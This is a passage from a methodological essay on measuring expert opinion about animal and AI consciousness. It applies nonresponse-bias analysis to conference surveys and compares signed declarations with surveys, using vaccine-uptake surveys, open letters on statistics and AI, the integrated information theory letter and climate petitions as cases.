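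The error is the gap between the average among respondents and the average in the whole population. The correlation is zero if people's opinions have nothing to do with whether they answer, and positive if those who would say yes answer more often. The letter f stands for the share of the population that answered. The standard deviation measures how divided the population is, and for a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split. Meng derives the formula by rearranging the definition of the error, so it holds however people came to answer, provided that the recorded answers are true.

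For the ASSC survey, f is 153/775, or 0.197, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 2.02. If the registrants are evenly split about flies and the correlation is 0.1, the error is 0.1 × 2.02 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points.

Most people would call a correlation of 0.1 small. Here, it would mean that about 24% of those who would tick "flies" answered the survey, compared with 16% of the others, a difference the people running the survey would be unlikely to notice. In the invented example of the 1,000 consciousness researchers, 60% of believers on the membership list answered, compared with 20% of the others, which gave a correlation of about 0.41.

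Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off. With a correlation of 0.1, the 153 ASSC answers are equivalent to about 25 answers from a random sample, because a random sample of 25 from an evenly divided population is typically off by 0.5/√25, which is again 10 points. The 300 answers in the invented example were equivalent to fewer than four.

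The same correlation is less misleading when opinion is lopsided. Suppose people who think current AI systems are conscious were less inclined to answer, with a correlation of −0.1. About 11% of registrants would then hold this view, compared with 5% of respondents. That is more than double, but it would still be accurate to say that few registrants hold it.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the survey itself because the data include only people who answered. Meng could estimate it for surveys about the 2016 US presidential election because the votes were later counted. For Trump voters it was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make a sample of 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For a given correlation, the error relative to ordinary sampling error grows with the square root of the population, so a tiny correlation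 does less harm in consciousness surveys, which have small populations. But there is no later count of what the 622 registrants who didn't answer think about flies, so nobody can check whether the correlation is tiny.

Meng's formula also shows the error in treating a list of signatures as a survey. Everyone on the list agrees, so apparent agreement is 100% and the error is the share of the field that disagrees. Meng shows that the correlation between responding and agreeing has a maximum, which depends on how many people respond and how many agree. A list that only supporters can join always reaches that maximum. With 536 signatures in a field of 5,000, the correlation is 0.53 if 30% of the field agrees and 0.12 if 90% agrees.

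### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Researchers can rarely check a survey of opinion against the truth, but they can check a survey of vaccination, because health authorities count the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest survey, by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's had about 75,000 in each round. The smallest, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, had about 1,000.

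By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's survey by 14. The Axios–Ipsos survey was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its margin of error had included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than 10 responses from a random sample. The survey's size also made its published margin of error so narrow that readers had no warning of the bias.

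Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and supplied internet access to people without it. Bradley and colleagues attribute the survey's accuracy to this careful recruitment, and they don't claim that small surveys are generally better. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped design and run the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the paper in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but object that they built it to detect changes and local outbreaks, for which a steady bias does little harm, and that Meng's formula measures only how well a survey estimates an overall average. In late March 2021, when the survey was near its worst at ranking the states by vaccination rate, a random sample would have needed nearly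 4,000 people to rank them as well. By early May, the survey's ranking agreed closely with the official one.

They also point out that the formula does not account for people who answer inaccurately. The objection is fair and also applies to consciousness surveys, where a higher response rate would not correct the answers of people who used "conscious" in a looser sense.

Repeating a survey at later ASSC meetings can show how attitudes are changing if the same sorts of people answer each time, even if those people are unrepresentative. The vaccine surveys seem not to have fully met this condition, since Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys also overestimated how quickly vaccination was rising.

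Surveys in Germany and India also had this problem. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* reports that an Indian survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was off by an average of 37%, while one with about 2,700 people was off by 14%.

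The vaccine surveys show that a bias of 10 points or more is quite ordinary, even when experienced, well-funded organisations run them. They don't show how biased the consciousness surveys are, because vaccination was politically charged in a way that fly consciousness is not, and their respondents differed from the rest of the population in education and race as well as in interest in the subject.

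### Assumptions that narrow the limits

The simplest way to narrow the worst-case bounds is to assume that people who didn't respond are not too different from those who did. If the share of ASSC registrants who didn't respond but would tick a given box is within 20 points of the share of respondents who ticked it, the range for flies narrows from 10.2–90.5% to about 36–68%. The range for current AI systems then narrows to about 1–21%.

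An analyst can also calculate how different nonrespondents would have to be from respondents to overturn a conclusion. Among respondents, 5% thought that some current AI systems are conscious. For this to be the majority view among the 775 registrants, 61% of nonrespondents would have to hold it. It is very hard to imagine why people with that opinion would have avoided the survey so thoroughly, so it is reasonable to conclude that most registrants would leave the box blank. For flies, 52% of respondents ticked the box, but this would be a minority view among registrants if slightly fewer than 50% of nonrespondents shared it. The survey therefore gives no good reason to think that a majority of registrants accept fly consciousness.

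Weighting is the most common remedy. A surveyor who uses it assumes that the members of each group who did not answer think like those who did. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes this kind of assumption as standard practice in government statistics. For the ASSC meeting, a larger survey by the organisers gives the approximate share of registrants in each discipline. The only answers published by discipline are those about flies, from both 2025 conferences. Weighting them to the ASSC shares changes the result by less than one percentage point.

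Even if weighting barely changes a survey's results, the people who answered may still be unrepresentative. Horowitz and Manski prove that weighting has no effect when the characteristics used for the weights are unrelated to opinion among respondents, and they suggest that this is why researchers so often find that weighting changes little. Neuroscientists and philosophers gave nearly the same answers about flies, so adjusting the proportion of each group could not have revealed much. This may also explain why reweighting had little effect in the 2020 survey of philosophers.

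Weights can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Horowitz and Manski examined a random sample of 6,812 young Americans, 1,256 of whom had no recorded employment status for 1991. Among the rest, 78.0% had a job. The rate for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 63.6%, if none of the people with missing answers had jobs, to 82.1%, if all of them did. The survey's published weights raised the estimate to 79.6%. That would be right only if 86.7% of the people with missing answers had jobs, but other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have been employed beforehand.

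Bradley and colleagues found much the same limitation in the Census Bureau's vaccine survey, which overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points even after the Bureau weighted it by education and race.

Following up is better because it produces new evidence about the people who didn't respond. Suppose the surveyors had picked 60 of the 622 nonrespondents at random and pursued them until all 60 answered. If 24 of them ticked "flies", the estimate for all registrants would be about 42%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Those 60 answers would have narrowed the range from 80 points to about 20. Some of the 60 would probably refuse, though, and each refusal would restore part of the original uncertainty. If 10 refused, the worst-case limits would be about 13 points apart, before allowing for sampling error.

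An easier way to estimate how non-respondents would have answered is to compare people who answered at once with people who needed a reminder, assuming that non-respondents resemble the latecomers. In the COVID-19 survey, agreement fell by two points, to 93.2%, between the halfway point and the close. If half the answers had arrived by the halfway point, agreement in the later half averaged 91.2%. Applying that figure to the non-respondents would give about 92% agreement among all the scientists invited. This estimate seems sensible, but people who ignore every reminder may do so for quite different reasons than people who answer late. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers report no comparison of early and late answers, but they offer their anonymised data on request.

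Knowing why people didn't answer can also narrow the limits, because cases that are missing for unrelated reasons can be set aside. In a study of HIV in Malawi, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), some test results were missing because of careless record-keeping, which had nothing to do with whether a person was infected. If a faulty spam filter had, at random, kept the invitation from 200 of the ASSC registrants who didn't answer, the limits for flies would be 13.7% and 87.1%. Something similar appears to have happened in the survey of AI researchers, where 1,143 of the 10,550 invitations never arrived. But so few of the people who received an invitation answered that leaving out the failed deliveries narrows the limits by less than a percentage point.

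### Why these methods fail for a declaration

None of these methods works on a list of signatures. Weighting requires the rate of agreement within each group, such as philosophers or neuroscientists. Everyone who signed agreed, so that rate is 100% in every group, and the weighted average is 100% whatever the weights. Comparing early and late signatories fails for the same reason, though the dates may show how news of the declaration spread.

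In some surveys, it is reasonable to assume that the rate of agreement among people who didn't respond is within 20 percentage points of the rate among those who did. This has no basis for a declaration, because signatories got onto the list by agreeing. Since all of them agree, the assumption would mean that at least 80% of non-signatories also agree, and that agreement in the field of 5,000 is at least 82%.

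The organisers of the New York Declaration never had a list of non-signatories, so they cannot follow them up and cannot tell a researcher who read the text and rejected it from one who never heard of it. The reasons for not signing are at least as varied as the reasons for not answering a survey.

A researcher could estimate the signing rate by asking a random sample of a learned society's members whether they agree with the declaration and whether they have signed it. If 40% of those who agreed had signed, and the same was true across the field of 5,000, then 536 signatures would imply that about 27% of the field agrees. But the researcher could already estimate agreement from the answers to the first question, without using the signatures.

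## Who signs, who does not, and why disagreement goes unrecorded

Andrews invited people to sign the New York Declaration only if they already agreed with its claims about animals, so researchers who did not sign left no record of their reasons.

### Six reasons for a missing name

Non-signatories fall into at least six groups, whose members would give quite different answers in a survey.

| Why the name is missing | View of the declaration | Likely answer in a survey with "yes", "no" and "undecided" |
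|---|---|---|
| Never saw the text | Unknown | Any of the three |
| Was not eligible to sign | Unknown | Any of the three |
| Agrees but dislikes public letters | Accepts it | Yes |
| Accepts one claim and rejects another | Accepts part of it | Yes to some questions, no to others |
| Is undecided | No settled view | Undecided |
| Disagrees | Rejects it | No |

On the list of signatories, all six look the same, because none of these people appear on it.

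Nobody knows how large each group is. Many researchers probably never saw the New York text, since news of it spread mainly through the organisers' colleagues, a one-day conference and the press. Few were ineligible, because the organisers accepted almost any advanced degree. The 2012 Cambridge signatories, by contrast, were people at the conference, so nearly all consciousness researchers had no chance to sign.

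Some people agree with a declaration and still won't sign it. They may think scientists should argue in papers, or they may advise a government and need to look impartial. Others can't sign because they accept only part of the declaration. For example, if it says there is a realistic possibility that both crabs and insects are conscious, a researcher who accepts this only for crabs can't sign it.

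"Undecided" also covers both a researcher who hasn't looked at the evidence on bees and one who has studied it for years and concluded that no evidence could settle the matter.

Silent dissenters are people who disagree with a declaration, don't sign it and don't object in public. The list of signatories doesn't show how many there are.

### Dissenters on the record

Some critics did speak up, including a scientist who objected from the front row at the New York launch. His objection is on record only because a reporter was in the room. The Hill does not name him or report what he thought about any particular animal. He could have accepted every claim in the text and still thought it unwise to publish them as a declaration.

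Birch names five present-day sceptics: the neuroscientists Edmund Rolls, Joseph LeDoux and Hakwan Lau, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Only Lau was responding to the New York declaration. For the other four, Birch cites work published between 2008 and 2019, before the declaration existed. They may well reject it too, but that is a guess, and they might reject different parts of it.

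Birch also calls himself "a reasonable skeptic", although he helped write the declaration. He means that he regularly makes the sceptical case as honestly as he can, to see how strong it is. So the word "sceptic" doesn't reliably separate people who would sign from those who wouldn't.

The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund is not on Birch's list. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), published less than six months after the launch, he defends an agnostic position and contrasts it with the declaration. He examines two experiments that other scientists have taken as evidence of animal consciousness.

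The organisers of the New York declaration cite a crow study in which brain activity matched the birds' signals about whether they had seen a faint light. Gutfreund argues that any decision about a faint stimulus would produce such a match, because if an animal responds differently to the same input on two occasions, something in its brain must also differ. Researchers have found similar activity in other species without claiming that it showed consciousness. He adds that if inferring consciousness from this activity were sound, the inference would apply to every animal that acts on uncertain information.

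In the other experiment, Ben-Haim and colleagues briefly showed rhesus monkeys a square on one side of a screen, just before a target appeared on the opposite side. When the square stayed up longer, the monkeys learned to expect the target on the opposite side and looked at it sooner. When the square appeared for only 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. Humans show the same pattern and report being aware of the longer square but not the 17-millisecond one. The experimenters concluded that the monkeys' behaviour also distinguished conscious from unconscious perception.

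Gutfreund calls this circular because it assumes what the experimenters set out to discover, which is whether an animal that responds like a human also feels like one. The human reports connect the pattern to experience only in humans. A character in Birch's dialogue answers this kind of argument by saying that we infer that children who cannot yet talk are conscious because that best explains their behavior. He thinks it would be a double standard to refuse the same inference for a dog.

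Lau, in The Transmitter, wanted scientists to develop more accurate ways of assessing consciousness. Gutfreund thinks better methods would not help, because the problem is "fundamental" and "unsolvable". He rejects the claim that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but he thinks our tendency to see animals as like ourselves is sensible and important in decisions about their welfare. He might therefore accept something close to the declaration's ethical claim. A survey with separate questions could record this combination of views, which people cannot express by signing the declaration or declining to sign it.

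Gutfreund cites Dawkins, Hampton and Roige as other authors who support the agnostic position. None of them is among Birch's five. If Birch's five names and Gutfreund's four, including his own, were random draws from everyone who holds such views, the chance of no overlap would be about 1 in 126 with nine such people, nearly one half with 30, and almost 1 with 3,000. The lack of overlap therefore suggests that there are more than nine dissenters, but it doesn't help decide between 30 and 3,000. Even the evidence for more than nine is weak, because the lists were not random. Birch was looking for prominent sceptics and Gutfreund for agnostics.

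Even a thorough count of published critics would not reliably measure how many researchers disagree. Researchers who think insects may be conscious can run experiments and publish papers on the question, while those who think it is unanswerable will usually study something else and may never write about it. However, an editor who wants a debate may make disagreement look more common than it is by giving one critic as much space as 500 supporters.

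### Why researchers might keep quiet

Social scientists have several theories about why people hide their opinions. Three could apply to declarations on consciousness, and they lead to different predictions.

Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold, to avoid the consequences of being honest. If it is common, researchers will answer differently when they are anonymous, and some signatories will not believe what they signed. Opinion may also appear to change suddenly, because people who were hiding a view can all reveal it once a few others have done so safely.

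In the 1970s, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is losing ground stop voicing it for fear of isolation. Their opinion then looks even rarer, and more people fall silent. On this theory, a well-publicised declaration could make sceptics quieter without changing their minds, because it would make scepticism seem less popular.

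Pluralistic ignorance arises when most people in a group privately hold a view but each thinks that most of the others do not. For example, students confused by a lecture may ask no questions because nobody else looks confused. The theory predicts that researchers will misjudge their colleagues' opinions and that publishing the results of an anonymous survey would change what they are willing to say.

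The best available evidence concerns how researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler et al. overestimated their colleagues' median forecast for 2034, while the AI specialists surveyed by Caviola and Saad underestimated their colleagues' median forecast for 2040. Neither survey shows that anyone kept quiet as a result, and nobody seems to have asked animal researchers to guess their colleagues' views in the same way.

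Preference falsification in consciousness research is still conjecture. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers compared named and anonymous respondents and found no difference on animals, but this is a weak test because the named respondents had revealed their identity only to the surveyors, not to the public.

The spiral of silence is also a conjectural explanation for unrecorded disagreement here. A few of the animal researchers surveyed by Zipple and colleagues would not have felt comfortable describing their beliefs at a professional meeting. But they did not say whether they thought they were in the minority, so it is unclear whether they feared isolation or were unsure about the animals.

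It isn't clear which side would feel more pressure to stay quiet. One of Birch's characters, who thinks animal consciousness is obvious, complains of a "culture of silence" about the suffering of animals on farms and in laboratories. If this character is right, some people who agree with the declaration don't say so, and researchers who work with animals may have reasons not to sign a text they believe. Birch says that some sceptics about fish sentience depend financially on the aquaculture industry. Since 2024, a young researcher might also hesitate to contradict a text signed by several of the best-known people in her field. A survey could test these possibilities by asking researchers what they believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and whether they would state their own view at a conference.

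Organisers sometimes present a declaration as a way to publicise views that experts hold but have not voiced publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls in one sentence for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In the introduction, the Center says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. The New York organisers had a related aim. According to Quanta Magazine, they believed that experts largely agreed in private conversation, but that other scientists and policymakers had not heard about this agreement.

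This can work if the organisers are right about what people think in private. If they are wrong, they may replace one mistaken impression with another, because readers see hundreds of names in favour and none against. The Cambridge Declaration shows how strong the impression can be. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, which Birch co-wrote, says the declaration "crystallised a scientific consensus", though nobody had measured opinion in the field and as few as 15 people may have signed it.

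### Signing with reservations

Signatures can also overstate agreement, because people who sign don't always agree with everything in the text. At the New York launch, Birch said that the signatories disagreed about the dimensions of animal consciousness and about what followed ethically.

The anthropologist Barbara King signed the declaration and then co-wrote a commentary criticising it. She signed because the text recognises that any re-examination of animal consciousness must include a wide range of animals. In the commentary, she and her co-authors argue that the research the declaration encourages often means keeping animals in captivity and subjecting them to painful experiments. They also think that living with companion animals is an important source of knowledge about animal minds that scientists undervalue. They want people to presume consciousness wherever there is any possibility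 of it, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who denies it.

King can consistently accept all three of the declaration's claims and object to the experiments that some of her fellow signatories conduct, because none of the claims recommends a research method. But a reader who saw only her name on the list would probably think she supports the research programme that the organisers hope to expand.

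Anil Seth signed despite a reservation about the format. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "not in favor of avalanches of open letters and the like", but had concluded that this one was "very much worth supporting". He thought its wording more careful than that of the Cambridge text, praised it for not trying to do "science by diktat", and hoped it would inform policy on animal welfare. If he had disliked open letters slightly more, or found the wording slightly worse, he might not have signed, even with the same views on insect consciousness.

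### What signatories say when someone asks them

Nobody seems to have surveyed the New York signatories about what they meant, but researchers have questioned the signatories of two other public statements.

In March 2019, the journal *Nature* published a commentary by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane calling on scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant". By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The three had invited other scientists to sign, mainly through email and social media, and 854 did.

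Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019), in *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, sent all 854 signatories an anonymous questionnaire of ten multiple-choice questions. They sent one invitation and no reminders, closed the survey after two weeks, and received 248 usable replies, a response rate of 29%.

| Answer | Share of the 248 respondents |
|---|---|
| Signed on the basis of a summary, without reading the draft | 17% |
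| Agreed with every word and claim in the published commentary | 15% |
| Agreed with the majority, or the large majority, of it | 78% |
| Thought the idea suited all fields of science | 38% |
| Were at least a little concerned that it might make the scientific literature worse overall | 39% |
| Signed to draw attention to the argument | 83% |
| Signed to make the argument more convincing | 31% |

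Only 15% of respondents agreed with "every single word" of the paper, but this is weak evidence of serious disagreement because few people would agree that fully with a paper by someone else. Most respondents (93%) agreed with at least the majority of it, and only three said they had signed despite agreeing with a minority of it.

Respondents had signed a call to drop the label "statistically significant", but they disagreed more when the questions became specific. Hardwicke and Ioannidis described a septic shock trial in which 43% of patients died under the older treatment and 35% under the newer one, a difference that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance. When asked whether the new treatment had "clearly reduced mortality", 61% of respondents agreed to some extent and 31% disagreed. David Spiegelhalter, a prominent statistician who had signed, had called the conclusion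 that there was no difference "appalling science".

Six respondents said they currently thought abandoning statistical significance was mostly not appropriate. This might be preference falsification, but they might also have changed their minds or signed to start a debate.

Hardwicke and Ioannidis also looked up the recent work of 100 randomly chosen signatories. Sixty-two had published a quantitative article in 2018, and 43 of them had used "significant" in its statistical sense in their most recent one. These scientists may have been persuaded only in 2019, or reviewers and editors may have insisted on the usual terms, as Hardwicke and Ioannidis acknowledge. Still, it would have been a mistake to infer from their signatures how they wrote their own papers.

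Ioannidis had publicly opposed the proposal, which gave him a reason to look for disagreement among its supporters. He and Hardwicke registered their plan in advance, published their data and invited comments from the commentary's three writers, who said they did not regard it as a petition. The low response rate is a bigger problem than Ioannidis's opposition. Signatories with doubts may have been glad to express them anonymously, or enthusiasts may have been more eager to answer, and Hardwicke and Ioannidis say they cannot tell which.

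In the survey, 196 of the 854 signatories said that they agreed with some of the published commentary but not all of it. At least 23% of signatories therefore had partial reservations, even if everyone who didn't respond agreed with all of it.

In the second study, signatories' views differed more from the text they had signed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it within about two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed.

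Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%), 21 of which were interviews.

Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from had much hope, when they signed, that the pause would happen. Several did not accept the letter's reasons either. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Struckman and Kupiec's summary in Communications of the ACM says that many of those they questioned did not advocate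 a pause and were not mainly worried about threats to human existence.

These signatories did agree that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up". A few took the letter's fears literally. James Koppel, whose signature counted the same as Vardi's, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

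Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased, so their findings can't be used to estimate what percentage of signatories disagreed with the letter. The findings do show that some well-known experts signed it despite largely disagreeing with the text, and were happy to explain why. These experts signed because they liked what they thought the letter would achieve. None of the reported motives was fear of what colleagues would think, so preference falsification doesn't describe these experts well.

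There are signs of a similar gap in "Pacing the Frontier", a more recent AI letter that Fortune (2026) reported on in July 2026. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said he had talked to many of its signatories and that "they don't want a pause", although they were concerned about how the technology was advancing. This is one person's account of private conversations, so it is weaker evidence than either study.

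The New York Declaration probably has more in common with the *Nature* commentary than with the pause letter, because its main claims are about evidence and its signatories include many specialists on that evidence. It is also much shorter than either, which leaves less to disagree with. For these reasons, most of its signatories probably accept most of it. But Seth had practical hopes for it, and others may have signed mainly to help animals or to win support for research. People signed by email, so the organisers should have their addresses and could fairly easily send a short anonymous questionnaire asking about each claim separately.

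### Whether a public signature deserves more trust

Defenders of declarations can reply that a scientist who signs an exaggerated claim about insects may lose the respect of colleagues, and that her name will remain on the list for years. Someone who ticks "flies" in an anonymous survey risks nothing and may spend two seconds on it. If people think harder when their reputation is at stake, 536 signatures might reflect more careful judgement than the same number of anonymous survey answers.

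Some evidence suggests that signatories consider a statement before they sign it. Of the signatories who answered Hardwicke and Ioannidis's survey, 77% said they had read the draft before signing, and a few had sent its authors questions or comments. Seth evidently thought about whether to sign. People answering a survey about consciousness, by contrast, may never have considered the question before, as Dreksler and colleagues warned about the AI researchers they surveyed.

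Signing is riskier for some people than for others. It was probably riskier for the first 40 people on the New York list, whose names appeared in the press on the day of the launch, than for the 500th, who joined a long list of respected colleagues. A tenured professor risks less than a postdoctoral researcher applying for jobs. Someone employed by an animal advocacy organisation may risk nothing by signing and could even benefit.

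Deciding whether to sign a statement is also different from deciding whether it is true. Vardi, a distinguished computer scientist, signed under his own name although he disagreed with most of the text. A potential signatory has to consider who else has signed, how journalists will report it and what good it might do, while an anonymous survey respondent can ignore all of that and answer the question.

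If signing a declaration is risky enough to deter people who have not thought about the question, it will also deter some who have thought about it and agree. Each signature may then be better evidence of what the signer believes, but the total will be a less reliable measure of how many people agree.

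## Signed statements and surveys in other scientific disputes

Measuring how well signatures reflect opinion across a field requires a signed statement and a survey about the same dispute. Two disputes allow at least a rough comparison. The first is among consciousness researchers, over whether one of their best-known theories is scientific. The second is over climate change, on which people have been collecting signatures and surveying scientists for decades.

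### The letter against integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form a unified whole. A number called Φ (phi) measures that degree. In September 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling for the theory to be labelled pseudoscience until researchers could test it as a whole.

The letter followed news coverage that June of experiments that tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. The experiments did not settle which was right, but Scientific American reported that some researchers objected to journalists presenting integrated information theory as a leading theory. The signatories disputed that status and warned that public acceptance of the theory could affect the care of coma patients, animal testing, abortion and the regulation of AI. Signing the letter meant endorsing all of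 these claims as well as the word "pseudoscience".

The letter does not clearly define "pseudoscience". Hakwan Lau, one of its writers, told the magazine that he meant something that has little scientific support but is misleadingly presented as well established. Some of his co-signatories were more concerned that nobody could test the theory's core assumptions. These are separate complaints, because a testable theory could also meet Lau's definition if its promoters overstated its support.

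Anil Seth, who does not support the theory, called the label "inflammatory". He thought the theory's core claims were harder to test than those of its rivals because they are more ambitious, but said some predictions about brain activity could be tested. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the experiments, said her team had tested the theory and even falsified one of its predictions. She considered some signatories close friends, and worried that the letter would damage a field that has always struggled for respect.

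Lau said he expected no consensus, but thought it worth showing that "a significant minority" would sign. Whether the 124 signatories are a significant minority depends on the size of the field. If it had only as many members as the 775 people registered for the 2025 ASSC meeting, they would be 16% of it. In the invented field of 5,000, they would be 2.5%.

Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case more fully in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*. They defined pseudoscience as unscientific claims falsely presented as science, and argued that the core claims of integrated information theory cannot be tested even in principle. Calculating Φ for a human brain would require working out how every component, at every scale of space and time, constrains the brain's past and future states. Researchers can do this exactly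 only for idealised systems with a few units. The theory also implies that some simple grids of logic gates are conscious even while inactive, which no observation could confirm or refute.

The critics separated these core claims from research that the theory merely inspired. For example, researchers stimulate the brain magnetically and measure the complexity of its response, which is lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking life. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that this is good science, but say that it doesn't support the theory because many other theories also predict the result. So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as testing the theory. Mudrik meant testing its predictions about brain activity, while the critics meant testing its claim that consciousness is integrated information.

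An accepted manuscript of the critics' paper lists 102 authors. The reply by Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, has 22 authors, who list 16 studies they regard as tests of the theory's core claims. These author counts don't measure how many researchers hold each view. Treating them as votes would imply that 82% of researchers consider the theory unscientific, but the 22 were mostly people who work on the theory and were defending it, and they had no need to recruit everyone who agreed with them. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) also rejected the charge in the same journal, and their paper, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, would add only two votes.

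### How surveyed researchers rated the theory

In the 2018–19 ASSC survey, Francken and colleagues asked respondents whether each of ten theories was promising. They report that 44.9% answered yes for integrated information theory, which put it fourth. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers give 43% for the same survey, and their figures for most other theories are also a little lower, perhaps because they included people who skipped a theory in the total.

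The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, by a critic of integrated information theory, rounds the result up to "almost 50%" and uses it against the letter, arguing that, right or wrong, this is plainly a leading theory. The survey supports that, but respondents were divided. Their answers varied more for integrated information theory than for any of the other nine theories, with a standard deviation of 1.15 points on the five-point scale. More people rated it promising than unpromising, so fewer than 45% were negative about it. Opponents could still have been a sizeable group, as Lau believed.

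By July 2025, nearly two years after the letter, 26% of ASSC respondents (40 of 153) ticked the theory as one of the "most promising". Although this share is low, it does not look like the result of a successful campaign when compared with the figures for other theories.

| Theory | Promising, 2018–19 | Most promising, 2025 | Share of earlier support lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | 55% | 46% | 16% |
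| Integrated information | 43% | 26% | 40% |
| Predictive processing | 58% | 32% | 45% |
| Recurrent processing | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Higher-order | 51% | 23% | 55% |

Three theories that nobody had called pseudoscience lost a larger share of their support than integrated information theory did. Average support for the theories listed fell from 35% of respondents in the earlier survey to 20% in 2025. The change from a scale to tick-boxes probably explains much of this fall, and the 2025 list was also longer. Integrated information theory came fourth both times. The letter may have turned a few supporters away from it, but these surveys provide no good evidence that it did.

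Lau also suspected that popular attention had pushed academics into taking the theory seriously. The 2018 survey by Michel and colleagues offered some evidence for this, since non-experts favoured the theory. But the theory also did fairly well among ASSC attendees, who know the field better than most. Publicity may have influenced them too, but a survey that asks only for people's opinions can't show how they formed them.

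### Why "promising" and "scientific" are different questions

Calling a theory promising is a prediction that it will do well, while calling it scientific is a judgement about what kind of claim it makes and whether evidence could count against it. A scientific theory can have little promise because experiments have already produced results that count against it. Someone could also call integrated information theory promising while agreeing with much of the letter, if they think the theory is untestable at present but contains an idea that will lead to a testable one.

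Counting the 74% of ASSC respondents who left the box blank in 2025 as supporters of the letter would therefore be a mistake. Seth is not a proponent of the theory and might well have left the box blank, yet he publicly opposed the letter. Francken and colleagues did not define "promising", so some respondents may have taken it to mean "likely to be true" and others "worth funding".

At least one poll, run by the website ComCensus, asked researchers directly whether they agreed with the letter. It invited researchers whose peer-reviewed papers from 2013 to 2023 matched a search for consciousness and theory. Of the 60 who answered, 8% (about five people) agreed fully, 20% (about 12) did not agree at all, and the other 43 or so were somewhere in between.

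A search like that would normally turn up thousands of authors, so the response rate was probably tiny and the percentages aren't reliable estimates for the field. The number of people who gave middle answers is still interesting. The letter combined several complaints, so a respondent might have agreed that the media overstated the theory's importance but still thought "pseudoscience" unfair. In PAC Lab's *Consciousness letter*, a signatory describes a separate, practical worry over what to tell American funding agencies about the theory's main claims.

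### Climate petitions and climate surveys

The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating the Oregon Petition in 1998. The petition's 31,487 American signatories, 9,029 of them with doctorates, deny that there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases are causing, or will cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere. Signatories needed only a bachelor's degree in a scientific field, and the organisers counted engineering and medicine as scientific fields. Well over ten million Americans have such a degree, so the signatories are at most about 0.3% of those eligible. The organisers' breakdown listed 39 signatories under climatology.

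Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed a defined group for *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009). They invited 10,257 Earth scientists at universities and government research bodies, and 3,146 (30.7%) answered. Of these, 82% said human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 77 climate specialists who published mostly on climate change and answered that question, 75 (97%) agreed. Among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, 47% agreed.

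Ten times as many people signed the petition as answered this survey, but we can't tell from that which view was more common among climate scientists. The two texts are also compatible, since someone who thinks that people are warming the planet, but not catastrophically, could sign the petition and answer yes to Doran and Zimmerman. A politician who cites the petition as evidence that scientists doubt human influence on the climate overstates what the signatories agreed to, as does a journalist who reports "realistic possibility" as "conscious".

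The survey has weaknesses too. Because 69% of the invited scientists did not respond, the 82% figure could have been as low as about 25% or as high as about 94% if everyone had answered. The well-known 97% figure is based on 77 specialists. Doran and Zimmerman identified them from their survey answers, so nobody knows how many other specialists were invited but did not respond.

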